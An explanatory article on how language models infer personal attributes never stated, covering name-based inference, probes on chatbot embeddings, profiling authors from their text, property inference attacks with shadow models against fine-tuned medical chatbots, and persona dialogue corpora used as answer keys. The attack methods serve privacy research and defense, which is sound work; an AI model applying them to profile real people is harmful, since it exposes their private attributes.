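# How language models infer personal attributes that were never written down, and how persona dialogue data tests it

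## What it means to leak an attribute that was never stated

A personal attribute is a fact about a person, such as age, sex, location, occupation, religion or political leaning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often infer such a fact about someone who never wrote it down. This is indirect leakage, in which a model reveals an attribute that appears in neither its training data nor the text it is given. Researchers study it with a method from computer security. They specify what an imagined adversary can see and measure how much that adversary learns.

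A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. During training, developers feed the model passages from a very large collection and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. "Trained on public text" means that most of the collection came from pages anyone could open, such as news sites, forums, encyclopedias and personal homepages. Such collections are too large for anyone to read through. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a single archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of the web that several developers train on. Some of the text was also never meant to be public. Brown, Lee and colleagues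 (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, mention leaked emails, private conversations that someone else pasted online, and posts that people made public by mistake.

### Memorization, association and inference

Ingrid Solberg is an invented nurse who lives in Bergen, on the west coast of Norway. Suppose a model's training data contains an old hospital newsletter with the line "Ingrid Solberg, ward nurse, lives in Bergen". If somebody types the beginning of that line and the model completes it, the model is reproducing a fact from its training data, which is called memorization.

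Now suppose the newsletter never existed. When asked about Ingrid Solberg, the model answers that she is probably a Norwegian woman. This is association, because the model relies on the many other Ingrids and Solbergs in its training data, where the name goes with being female and Norwegian. Association gets her sex and country right, but it would get her city right only by luck and would be wrong about an Ingrid Solberg who grew up in Minnesota.

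A model can infer a person's attributes without knowing their name. Suppose an unsigned forum post complains about weeks of rain and about waiting for Bybanen after a night shift on the ward. Bybanen is Bergen's light rail, and people who work nights on a ward mostly work in hospitals. A model that combines these clues and answers "Bergen, hospital worker" has inferred two attributes of the author, even though its training data mentioned only Bybanen and nothing about the author.

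Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, were the first to separate memorization from association. They took 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of company emails in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. When they prompted the largest model with the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, it reproduced 8.80% of the addresses. When they gave it only the owner's name, the best prompt, which imitated an email header, recovered 1.24%. The prompt "the email address of ... is" recovered one address. GPT-Neo is much smaller than current models, and the rates rose with model size, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

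Huang and colleagues used "association" narrowly, to mean recalling a stored address from its owner's name. But a model can also guess an address correctly from a name without having stored it, and their experiment shows how well guessing can work. When they gave the largest model five sample addresses from the right domain, it completed 37% of the targets correctly, while a simple rule based on common address patterns completed 47%.

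The causes differ too, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Their list of 21 risks has separate entries for leaking private information and for correctly inferring it. A model leaks information because it acts as a "storage device" for its training data. It can infer information correctly without any data about the person, by using correlations among other people. In 2021 they could label leaking as an observed risk, but inference only as an anticipated one whose likelihood was still unclear. They also noted that a wrong inference can do harm if an employer or a surveillance agency acts on it. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, call the distinction between leaking and inferring fundamental.

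### What deleting training data can and cannot do

A developer who wants to protect Ingrid can delete her name or repeated passages from the training data. Both measures work against memorization. Without her name, the newsletter line no longer ties a city to her. Removing copies helps because, as Makhlouf and colleagues found, the extraction of training data increases with the number of times it occurs.

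Neither measure does much to stop a model from inferring that someone who mentions the tram lives in Bergen. The model learns about Bybanen from timetables, news reports and travel guides, which contain no personal data. Inference by association is almost as hard to prevent, because the link between "Ingrid" and "Norwegian woman" comes from everyone else with that name. Removing all names from the training data would weaken the link, but the model would then be unable to identify the author of *Hamlet*.

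Deleting a person's messages may not prevent even memorization of their private information, because other people can repeat it. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks her about custody of the children, and Bob then tells Charlie. If a developer deletes Alice's messages, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. If the developer deletes the whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie remains. Filters that remove duplicate text can also miss information repeated in different words. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of files about shell companies, for about a year before publishing, and their emails would have contained the same secret in many different wordings.

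Brown and colleagues also examine differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about training. A training algorithm A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, it is hard to tell from the finished model whether a given record was in the data. Brown and colleagues object that secrets spread across many people's records, so protecting one record does not protect the secret. Attribute inference poses a simpler problem, because Ingrid may have no record in the data. If so, the guarantee holds trivially for her, but the model still recognizes the tram.

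Their own standard is much stricter. A model that preserves privacy should guarantee that a user's data cannot appear or be inferred outside the context where the user expected it to appear. They conclude that developers should train only on text that its writers intended for the public. That would help Alice but not Ingrid, because a tram timetable is intended for the public.

Most research, however, has gone into other problems. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data and 43.6% were about direct exposure of users' chats, a group that included much work on encryption and on training without central data collection. Attribute inference was the subject of 5.8%. Mireshghallah and Li consider this a serious misallocation because they think verbatim recall of rarely repeated web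 text poses little danger. They do regard memorization as a real risk in fine-tuning, when a model is trained further on a smaller collection of data.

The imbalance is probably real, but the 5.8% figure is rough. Mireshghallah and Li classify papers on "attribute inference attacks" as training-data leakage, so the count depends on what each paper's authors meant by the term. The ten-year window also includes many years before models could profile people from ordinary text. They report that such work began to grow rapidly only in 2024, and that earlier papers in the category mostly dealt with embeddings.

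### Four routes

An attribute can reach an adversary through a name, a hidden state, a chatbot's reply, or a question about someone's text.

Inferring attributes from a name requires the least of an adversary, who might be a landlord or a stalker using an ordinary chatbot and seeing only its answers. The target need not have written anything. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 EU residents entered their own full names into a tool that queried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Among participants who checked their sex or gender, the model was right 94.4% of the time. Across all attributes, accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for people who thought it did not, which suggests association. But accuracy was also higher for facts that participants had seen or put online (60.8%)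 than for the rest (32.2%), a pattern that memorization would produce. It is hard to tell from the model's answers alone how much each contributes.

Inferring attributes from hidden states requires an adversary with more access. Before a model produces a word, it turns the text it has received into lists of numbers called hidden states. A hidden state used as a summary of a sentence, for example in a search system, is an embedding. In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) considered an adversary who obtains the embedding of each thing a user says to a chatbot but has no access to the model's parameters. The adversary could be a curious service provider or someone who intercepts the traffic between an app and the model. The adversary runs other conversations, whose speakers' attributes are known, through the same chatbot and uses the resulting embeddings to train a probe,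 a small classifier that predicts the attribute from an embedding. The adversary then applies the probe to strangers' embeddings.

When the leak comes through a chatbot's replies, the adversary is anyone who can chat with it. Developers give some chatbots a persona, a short list of facts such as "I am a vegan". *Persona Authentication through Generative Dialogue* (2021) describes a second model that learns which questions to ask, and reports that its questions drew out more of the persona than unspecific chat did. A chatbot that adapts to real users exposes them in the same way. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested what a model had learned about a user during a conversation by asking directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for instance by requesting books about people from the user's background. The researchers suspected that models might refuse the direct question but answer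 the indirect one.

An adversary who has a sample of someone's writing, perhaps from a public forum or a leaked chat log, can paste it into a model and ask for the author's age, sex or city. The adversary needs no special training and no other data about the author. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) formalized this setting, along with a variant in which the adversary runs a chatbot that steers its users into supplying clues to these attributes.

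### How leakage is scored

Scoring any of these attacks requires knowing the right answers, which is why conversations between speakers with assigned personas are useful. The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first guess is right. Top-3 accuracy also counts a case if the second or third guess is right. If the model's guesses for Ingrid are Stavanger, Bergen and Oslo, she counts towards top-3 accuracy but not top-1. Top-3 accuracy makes sense for cities or occupations, but it is useless for an attribute with two possible values because two guesses cover both.

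Accuracy means little without the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 78 people in a sample of 100 are men, a program that answers "male" every time without reading anything scores 78%. A model with 80% accuracy gets only two more people right, and a score like that typically varies by chance by about four percentage points (one standard error) in a sample of this size.

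The 80% figure also doesn't show which people the model labels correctly. Weighted F1 shows more because it uses the precision and recall for each class. For women, precision is the share of people labeled as women who are women, and recall is the share of women whom the model labels as women. Each class's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size.

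| Guesses for 78 men and 22 women | Accuracy | Women identified | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 78% | 0 of 22 | 0.68 |
| Right about 76 men and 4 women | 80% | 4 of 22 | 0.75 |
| Right about 62 men and 18 women | 80% | 18 of 22 | 0.81 |

The models in the middle and last rows have the same accuracy. But the last has clearly learned something about how the women write, while the middle one's predictions barely differ from the constant guess. Weighted F1 distinguishes the two models, but it also needs a baseline, because the constant guess already scores 0.68.

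Real samples are often this lopsided. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a model infer the gender of 1,057 ChatGPT users, 697 men and 360 women, from their chat histories. The model reached a weighted F1 of 0.76, against 0.52 for always guessing "male", but it identified only half of the women. In an Indian subgroup of 174 men and 38 women, its score was 0.88, but always guessing "male" would score about 0.74 there, so the model's lead over the baseline shrinks from 0.24 to 0.14.

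When there are many possible answers, always guessing the most common one is rarely right, so even a low accuracy can be alarming. Li and colleagues tested their probe on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations whose speakers were assigned personas. The probe had to pick the right persona statement out of 4,332, and it did so 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always naming the most common statement.

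## How training on public text teaches a model to guess who is writing

Training text rarely comes with labels for its writers' age, sex or city. A model learns to estimate these attributes anyway, because doing so helps it predict the next word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the authors in a collection are British and always write "colour", while the other half are American and always write "color". One passage reads "We painted the flat a horrible", and one of the two spellings comes next. A model that ignores the author can do no better than give each spelling a probability of 50%. A second model has learned that 95% of the people who write "flat" in this collection are British, so it gives "colour" 95%. Training penalizes a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the first model's penalty is always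 1. The second model's penalty is 0.07 when the author is British and 4.32 when the author is American, which averages 0.29. Training lowers the average penalty, so it pushes the first model to predict more like the second.

If *a* stands for an attribute of the author, such as nationality, the probability of the next word is a sum over the attribute's possible values:

p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(next word | text, a) × p(a | text)

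The last factor is the probability that the author has attribute *a*, given the text so far. The factor before it is the probability that an author with that attribute would write this word next. For "colour", the sum is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The formula implies that estimating an attribute helps prediction only if the attribute affects how people write. Nationality affects spelling, so a model with a poor estimate of p(a | text) predicts spelling poorly. Blood type has almost no effect on writing, so the first factor is almost the same for every *a*, and training does little to improve the model's estimate of the second.

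But the formula is a rule of probability that holds for any predictor, whatever happens inside it. A model could learn a direct link from "flat" to "colour" without anything in its hidden states that corresponds to "British". One reason to expect a model to estimate nationality as an intermediate step is that this takes fewer connections. Linking each of 100 British clues directly to each of 100 British words takes 10,000 connections, while linking every clue and every word to a single estimate of nationality takes only 200. Experiments are needed to show whether a network actually forms such an estimate.

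### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, ran an experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network, of an older design than today's models, on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote which.

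A probe that read the network's hidden state halfway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is about as high as accuracy can go, assuming the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap. An O-type author draws five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, and the article so far then looks exactly like one by an A-type or B-type author. Even a perfect reader would therefore misjudge about 2% of articles.

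The network also used its estimate. When Andreas started it from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it can pick up information that a network carries but never uses.

For real text, Andreas relies on a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. They found that a single number in the network's hidden state predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that number at its highest or lowest value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

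Beliefs and product opinions are not personal attributes in the way that age or city is, and Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author. He opens with a failure in which a version of GPT-3 continued a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model contradicted this by having the narrator recall that she always made it for them as a child. More direct evidence comes from probes of a chatbot's representation of its user, which belong with the other work on hidden states.

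### From a hook turn to Melbourne

Sometimes the next word a model has to predict is a personal attribute of the author. People on public forums frequently write "as a nurse" or "here in Bergen", often near other clues to their job or location. When a model predicts the word after "here in", it is guessing the author's city, and the word the author wrote shows whether the guess was right. Public text therefore contains many examples that train a model to infer attributes from such clues.

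Consider a comment that begins "Ten years of driving and I'm still scared of hook turns. Here in". A hook turn is a maneuver, best known from Melbourne, in which a driver who wants to turn right waits on the left side of the road until the lights change, which keeps the tram tracks clear. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let 0.5% of comments in the training data come from Melbourne, and let a Melburnian be 200 times likelier than anyone else to mention a hook turn. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds:

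odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 199, or a probability of about 50%. One phrase has made Melbourne by far the best guess, although it is still wrong about half the time. If the comment contains a second, independent clue with a ratio of 10, the odds become 2,000 to 199 and the probability rises to about 91%.

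Two clues are independent if, both among Melburnians and among everyone else, people who give the first are no more likely than others to give the second. Real clues often aren't independent. Suppose the second clue is "parma", a word for chicken parmigiana that is common in Melbourne. A Melburnian might be ten times as likely to use it as the average English speaker. But the people elsewhere who mention hook turns are mostly other Australians, and some of them say "parma" too. If Melburnians who mention hook turns are only twice as likely to say "parma" as other people who mention them, the probability that the writer is from Melbourne is 67% after both clues. A model that still multiplied the odds by 10 would report 91%, but its guess of Melbourne would be wrong a third of the time. If the second clue only repeats the first, both groups are equally likely to give it, and the probability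 stays at 50%.

Dependence between two clues can also make them stronger together than separately. If people outside Melbourne who give one clue nearly all live in Brisbane, and those who give the other nearly all live in Zurich, then hardly anyone outside Melbourne gives both.

A language model can learn how clues combine instead of multiplying their ratios as if they were independent. Its training text contains combinations of clues, and training penalizes too much confidence about a combination as well as too little. This correction works best for combinations common in the training data. The model has to extrapolate for rare ones, so its confidence about them is less trustworthy.

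The starting probability matters as well, and the same sentence can justify different degrees of confidence on different sites. On an Australian drivers' forum, far more than 0.5% of comments come from Melbourne, but the ratio for "hook turn" is much lower than 200 because drivers in Sydney have heard of hook turns.

### What a name gives away

A model can draw on a name in the same way as on a longer text. The study by Staufer and Morehouse, of the Technical University of Berlin and Columbia University, tested how much a model can infer from the names of people who are not famous. The 303 people who entered their names into the study's tool, LMP2, lived in 19 EU countries. They were mostly young, and 62% were men and 89% were white. Another 155 EU residents only answered a survey.

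Each participant using LMP2 chose three of 50 attributes and typed in the true answers. The tool put the participant's name into sentences such as "Ingrid Solberg lives in", in up to five wordings, and added a two-letter fragment to the end, which it told GPT-4o to repair. The two letters came either from the true answer or from one of 20 random pairs. For a participant living in Bergen, some of the sentences would have ended in "lives in Be". The tool ranked the completions mainly by how often each occurred, and the participant judged whether the top one was right.

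| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top guess right | Said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

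Overall, 45% of the top guesses were right. Staufer and Morehouse emphasize that GPT-4o reached at least 60% on 11 of the 50 attributes, but that count overstates how well the model infers attributes. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which it got right for seven of the eight who asked. Another is awards received, which only three people chose. The figure for sexual orientation is also hard to interpret, because always answering "heterosexual" would probably score about as well.

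Most of the model's correct guesses seem to rely on statistical associations with names. A first name usually reveals sex, and a full name often reveals a native language. A name is weak evidence of a person's job, and the model almost never got occupations right, even though most participants who chose that attribute said their occupation could be found online. If the model were recalling stored facts, it should do better on people who share their name with few others, but accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones. The gap reported earlier between people whose names reveal their background and people whose names do not also fits this explanation.

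Staufer and Morehouse also put the same kind of question to eight models about 100 public figures with long Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o gave the correct date of birth 83% of the time. A random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 attempts, and would still be right far less than 83% of the time with two digits supplied, so the model must have learned these dates from its training data. The 4% for ordinary participants suggests that it had stored few of theirs. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorization rose with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models seldom produced the right email address when it had rarely appeared with its owner's name in the training data.

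As the previous section reported, the model was right nearly twice as often about facts that participants had seen or put online as about other facts, which seems to suggest memorization. But people put different kinds of facts online. Sex or gender alone makes up about a fifth of the online group, and the model can infer it from a first name. Some of the difference therefore comes from which attributes are online, though the rest may well come from memorization.

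The two-letter hints are a more serious problem because they could explain why GPT-4o was fairly accurate for people with blue eyes. Staufer and Morehouse cite that accuracy to argue that the model was not simply naming the most common eye color. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could only come from the true answer, and a sentence that ends in "eye color is bl" has one obvious completion whoever the subject is. LMP2 corrects for what the model outputs for a generic "Person", but the correction has little effect on a ranking that depends almost entirely on frequency.

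A check on famous people shows how much the format can matter. The method from Staufer's earlier paper gives no hint and compares the probability of a true sentence with those of false alternatives. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it found the right sex or gender in 5.6% of prompts, while the version with hints found it in 53.9%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the hint may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures in the table are better read as upper estimates of what GPT-4o could infer from a name alone.

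Models also answered confidently about people who do not exist. Staufer and Morehouse made up 100 names by combining first names and surnames from different countries. Confidence, measured by how strongly the completions converged on one value, was lower for these names than for famous ones, but several models still repeatedly returned "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Among the real participants, GPT-4o got handedness right for one person in 17, although answering "right-handed" every time would have been correct for most of them.

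The follow-up paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, concludes that a correct answer is not enough to determine whether the model memorized or inferred it. Comparisons between groups of people, like those above, can show which is more likely overall, but not which happened for a particular participant.

Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a violation of their privacy and were unsure about another 9%. Yet 72% wanted the option of having models erase or correct what they generate about them. Participants may have reported few violations partly because of what they chose to test. In the survey, respondents were most worried about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users tried their phone number or a medical condition.

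### Leaks about groups

A model can reveal facts about a group without identifying anyone in it. To predict well from the first word of a document, it has to learn how common each kind of author is. When it writes documents, the mix of imaginary authors resembles the real mix. Andreas trained his network on equal shares of the three author types. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. Someone who had never seen the encyclopedia could have estimated the committee's composition from these articles.

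Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested email addresses, turned this into an attack. Their paper, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, introduces a benchmark called PropInfer. A hospital might fine-tune a model on conversations between patients and doctors and want to hide how many of the patients have HIV. A company might want to hide that most of its customers have low incomes. In both cases, the attacker wants to learn a percentage rather than anything about a particular person.

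The team used ChatDoctor, a collection of medical questions with doctors' answers. They drew sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, and fine-tuned models on each set in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's words. In the second, it saw the patient's words but learned to predict only the doctor's answer.

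One attack needs only access to the model. The adversary enters an opening such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", lets the model continue it 2,000 times, and counts how many of the imaginary patients are women. The other attack needs similar conversations and knowledge of how the developer fine-tuned the model. The adversary trains several dozen "shadow models" on data with known shares of women, records how often each model uses certain words, and fits a formula that predicts the share from those frequencies. "Her", "his" and "female" were among the most useful words.

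These are the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points, across the three shares of women:

| Method | Model learned the whole conversation | Model learned only the doctor's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Asking the model for the percentage | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Counting imaginary patients | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Word counts and shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Asking directly was nearly useless, since a model cannot access a tally of its own training data. Counting patients was very accurate when the model had learned to write the patients' part, and 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. It failed when the model had learned only the answers, as the formula at the start of this section suggests. If the patient's words are always given, knowing how many patients are women does not help the model predict the answers. The model then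 falls back on its original training. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 made 62.6% of its imaginary patients women, so the largest error, almost 24 points, occurred when the true share was 30%.

Diagnoses leaked under both kinds of training, probably because doctors mention them too. In a larger set of 50,000 conversations, 5.1% concerned mental disorders. The estimate from Llama 3 was off by 0.6 percentage points after training on whole conversations and by 1.4 after training on answers. Childbirth accounted for 10.6% of the conversations, and the estimates were off by 4.6 and 7.7 points, respectively. The model had hardly ever mentioned childbirth before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic.

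A year later, largely the same team proposed a defense in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). The defense uses two techniques from ordinary safety training for a different purpose, to push the share of women among the imaginary patients toward a value the developer chooses, here 50%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model pairs of its own outputs. If women are too rare, the output with a female patient counts as the better one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards whichever sex is currently too rare and stops when the share is close enough to the target. Neither technique needs the original data, so a developer can apply them to a finished model.

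The defense worked against an adversary who counts the women in the model's output. Without it, the share of women produced by Llama 1, an older model trained here on whole conversations, was on average 14.3 points away from 50%, because it followed the training data. GRPO reduced the distance to 3.5 points and DPO to 4.3, with almost no loss in the quality of the medical answers. The team also tried four prompts that the defense had not used, such as a request to imagine someone at a consultation. On these, the adversary's error rose from 4.2 points to 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 13 points, so some information still leaked when the adversary varied the prompt.

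Word counts leaked more. For models trained on whole conversations, the shadow-model attack was still more accurate than a constant guess after either defense. On the new prompts, the frequency of "her" still correlated with the true share of women at 0.90 or above. The correlation for "his" went from −0.93 to +0.54 under DPO, so models trained on more women now tended to write "his" more often. The preference training may have overshot. An adversary who knew about the defense could also apply it to the shadow models and learn to read the reversed signal, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

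Their measure of success can also be misleading. In a test with two diagnoses, they set both targets at 5%, and the true share of mental disorders happened to be 5.1%. DPO therefore made the adversary's estimate more accurate, reducing the error from 2.9 points to 0.6. This doesn't necessarily count against the defense, because an adversary who sees 5% cannot tell whether it is the true share or the target. A better test is whether the outputs still change when the training data changes, and the word counts indicate that they do.

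Both techniques change only the patients the model invents. They don't stop it from inferring the sex or age of a real patient who describes her symptoms.

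## Dialogue corpora with assigned personas, and what chatbots trained on them disclose

To build a persona dialogue corpus, researchers give each speaker a persona made of invented facts, have the speakers talk in pairs, and keep the personas as an answer key. Real conversations seldom come with an answer key, and making one requires asking people for facts they may want to keep private.

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, the corpus behind most of the work described here, to make chatbots less dull. The corpus originally had nothing to do with privacy. Chatbots of the time had no consistent personality because they had learned from many different speakers at once, and they often fell back on answers like "I don't know".

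### How crowdworkers built PersonaChat

The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected the corpus in three stages. In the first, workers wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. They saw one example, about a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. The team instructed them not to use facts about themselves.

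In the second stage, other workers reworded every persona because Zhang and colleagues expected speakers to repeat their persona lines almost word for word. That would let a program match speakers to personas just by counting shared words. A reworded line had to avoid the important words of the original. If the original was about a father who worked for Ford, the new line could mention his job with a carmaker but could not name Ford again. Some new lines only had to fit the same person. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

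In the third stage, the team paired workers at random and gave each a persona in its original wording, which the partner could not see. The workers had to chat naturally and get to know each other, in six to eight short messages each. The software rejected messages that copied the persona. In an early trial people talked about themselves too much, so the team also told them to ask their partners questions. The result was 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances, of which 968 dialogues were for testing. (The conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives slightly higher totals.)

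In one conversation, a worker with the persona line "I am an artist" never uses the word "artist", but says while chatting about television, "I usually spend my time painting". The partner can infer from this that the worker is an artist. The partner, in turn, mentions having no children, although the partner's persona doesn't mention children. Because speakers improvise details like this, the corpus has correct answers only for the few facts that the researchers assigned.

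Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that the conversations reveal the personas. They took chats between workers and their best bot and used a simple word-matching program to compare each worker's messages with the true persona and 100 others. They report an accuracy of 94.3%, which is the average share of wrong personas that the program ranked below the true one. Guessing would score about 50%, and at 94.3%, five or six of the 100 wrong personas still rank above the true one on average. Still, a few short messages revealed a lot about the persona, and the program did better as the chat went on. For single persona lines, the error rate fell from 47% after two messages to 17% after seven.

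The bot's messages also revealed information about the worker, just as Bob's question about custody revealed Alice's divorce. Given only the bot's messages, the program chose the worker's true persona in 75% of comparisons. This rose to 89% when the bot had no persona of its own, perhaps because it then talked less about itself and responded more to the worker's interests.

In *Learning to Predict Persona Information for Dialogue Personalization without Explicit Persona Description*, Zhou, Li and Li (2021) trained a model to predict personas from PersonaChat conversations. Its predictions made a chatbot's replies more consistent and engaging, and the model also worked on other datasets.

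### Which utterance supports which fact

PersonaChat records each speaker's persona but not which utterance reveals which line of it. A privacy test needs labels that link the two. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) provided the first large set of those labels, again for a purpose other than testing privacy. Its purpose was to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves, for example by claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

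Workers reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached the triple to an utterance by a speaker with that persona if the utterance contained the triple's last item, here "dog", or if its words were very similar to those of the persona sentence. Two sentences with the same triple counted as supporting each other. For example, the dataset pairs a speaker's remark that music "helps me focus for my chess tournaments" with "i like to play chess". The training set has 310,110 labeled pairs. A model trained on it labeled 88% of test pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label.

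For privacy research, the weakness is that the program attached triples mostly to utterances that name the fact. It would probably miss the link between painting and being an artist. The labels are also noisy. Welleck and colleagues had three people check each of the 16,500 test pairs, and a majority confirmed the label for only 75% of them.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, used Dialogue NLI's labels to train a model to summarize an utterance as a triple, then ran it on 5.6 billion comments that real people had written on Reddit. After filtering, they had 36 million personas, which they used to train a more consistent chatbot. They merged triples only within a single discussion, so they did not compile a lasting file on each user, though the method could be used to do so.

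Speaker persona detection tests whether a whole conversation identifies its speaker. In *Detecting Speaker Personas from Conversational Texts*, Gu, Ling and colleagues gave a program one side of a PersonaChat dialogue and asked it to pick the correct persona from 10 or 100 candidates. They used the reworded personas to make word matching less useful. Scoring a persona worked best when the program found the persona line that best fit each utterance and added up the scores over all utterances. Relying on the single most revealing utterance worked less well, so the clues in a conversation accumulate. One reason Gu and colleagues give for wanting such a program is that users may decline to fill in a profile because of privacy concerns, but the program would infer the profile those users chose not to give.

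Using invented speakers avoids an ethical problem. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that other researchers can repeat a test only if its data is public, but publishing real people's secrets would violate their privacy. PersonaChat let Li, Song and Fan test their attack on embeddings without exposing anyone. SynthPAI, a later collection of comments by invented authors, does the same for attacks that question a model about a text.

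The disadvantage of assigning personas is that they change what people talk about much more than how they write. A retired Texan who plays a student from London will mention lectures but probably still write like a Texan. The dialect, spelling and other writing habits in PersonaChat are the worker's own, but the answer key covers only the persona. The corpus therefore tests inference from topics, and it could make a model that relies on style look worse than it is. Workers also bring up the persona's facts more often than they would in an ordinary chat, because they have just read five of them and have to get acquainted within eight messages.

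### A detector for leaking sentences

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2020) turned PersonaChat into a privacy test in *Personal Information Leakage Detection in Conversations*. They were thinking of assistants that act for their owners, such as Google Duplex, which makes reservations at restaurants and hair salons. Such an assistant may know its owner's home address and vacation plans. Xu and colleagues wanted a program that checks each sentence before the assistant sends it and asks the owner to approve the risky ones.

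The PERSONA-LEAKAGE dataset covers the 968 test dialogues and pairs every utterance with every line of the speaker's persona, for a total of 67,601 pairs. Three workers judged whether the utterance in each pair indicated the persona line, and a pair counted as aligned if at least two of them said yes. They aligned 6,894 pairs, about 10% of the total or 3.6 per speaker. Because people judged the pairs, hints could count as well as plain statements, so the number of aligned pairs doesn't show how much inference a reader needs.

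Five other workers judged whether the persona lines were sensitive. They imagined advising a friend from a vulnerable group and marked a line as sensitive if the friend would rather not tell it to a stranger. Of 972 lines, 306 (31%) were marked as sensitive by at least three workers.

The detector starts with embeddings of the utterances and persona lines, each a list of 768 numbers from a language model called BERT. A matrix converts these into lists of 256 numbers, and training changes only this matrix. The score for an utterance *u* and a persona line *p* is the cosine similarity of their lists:

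score(u, p) = (u · p) / (|u| × |p|)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Xu and colleagues did not train the detector on aligned pairs, since labeling them is expensive. They used only the information that PersonaChat already contains, namely who said what and who had which persona. Let S(U, P) be the overall similarity between a speaker's utterances U and their persona P. The program replaces the persona with a random other one, P′, and the utterances with someone else's, U′. Then it adjusts the matrix to reduce

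max(0, α − S(U, P) + S(U, P′)) + max(0, α − S(U, P) + S(U′, P)).

This is contrastive training. The penalty disappears once the true combination is more similar than both false ones by at least the margin α.

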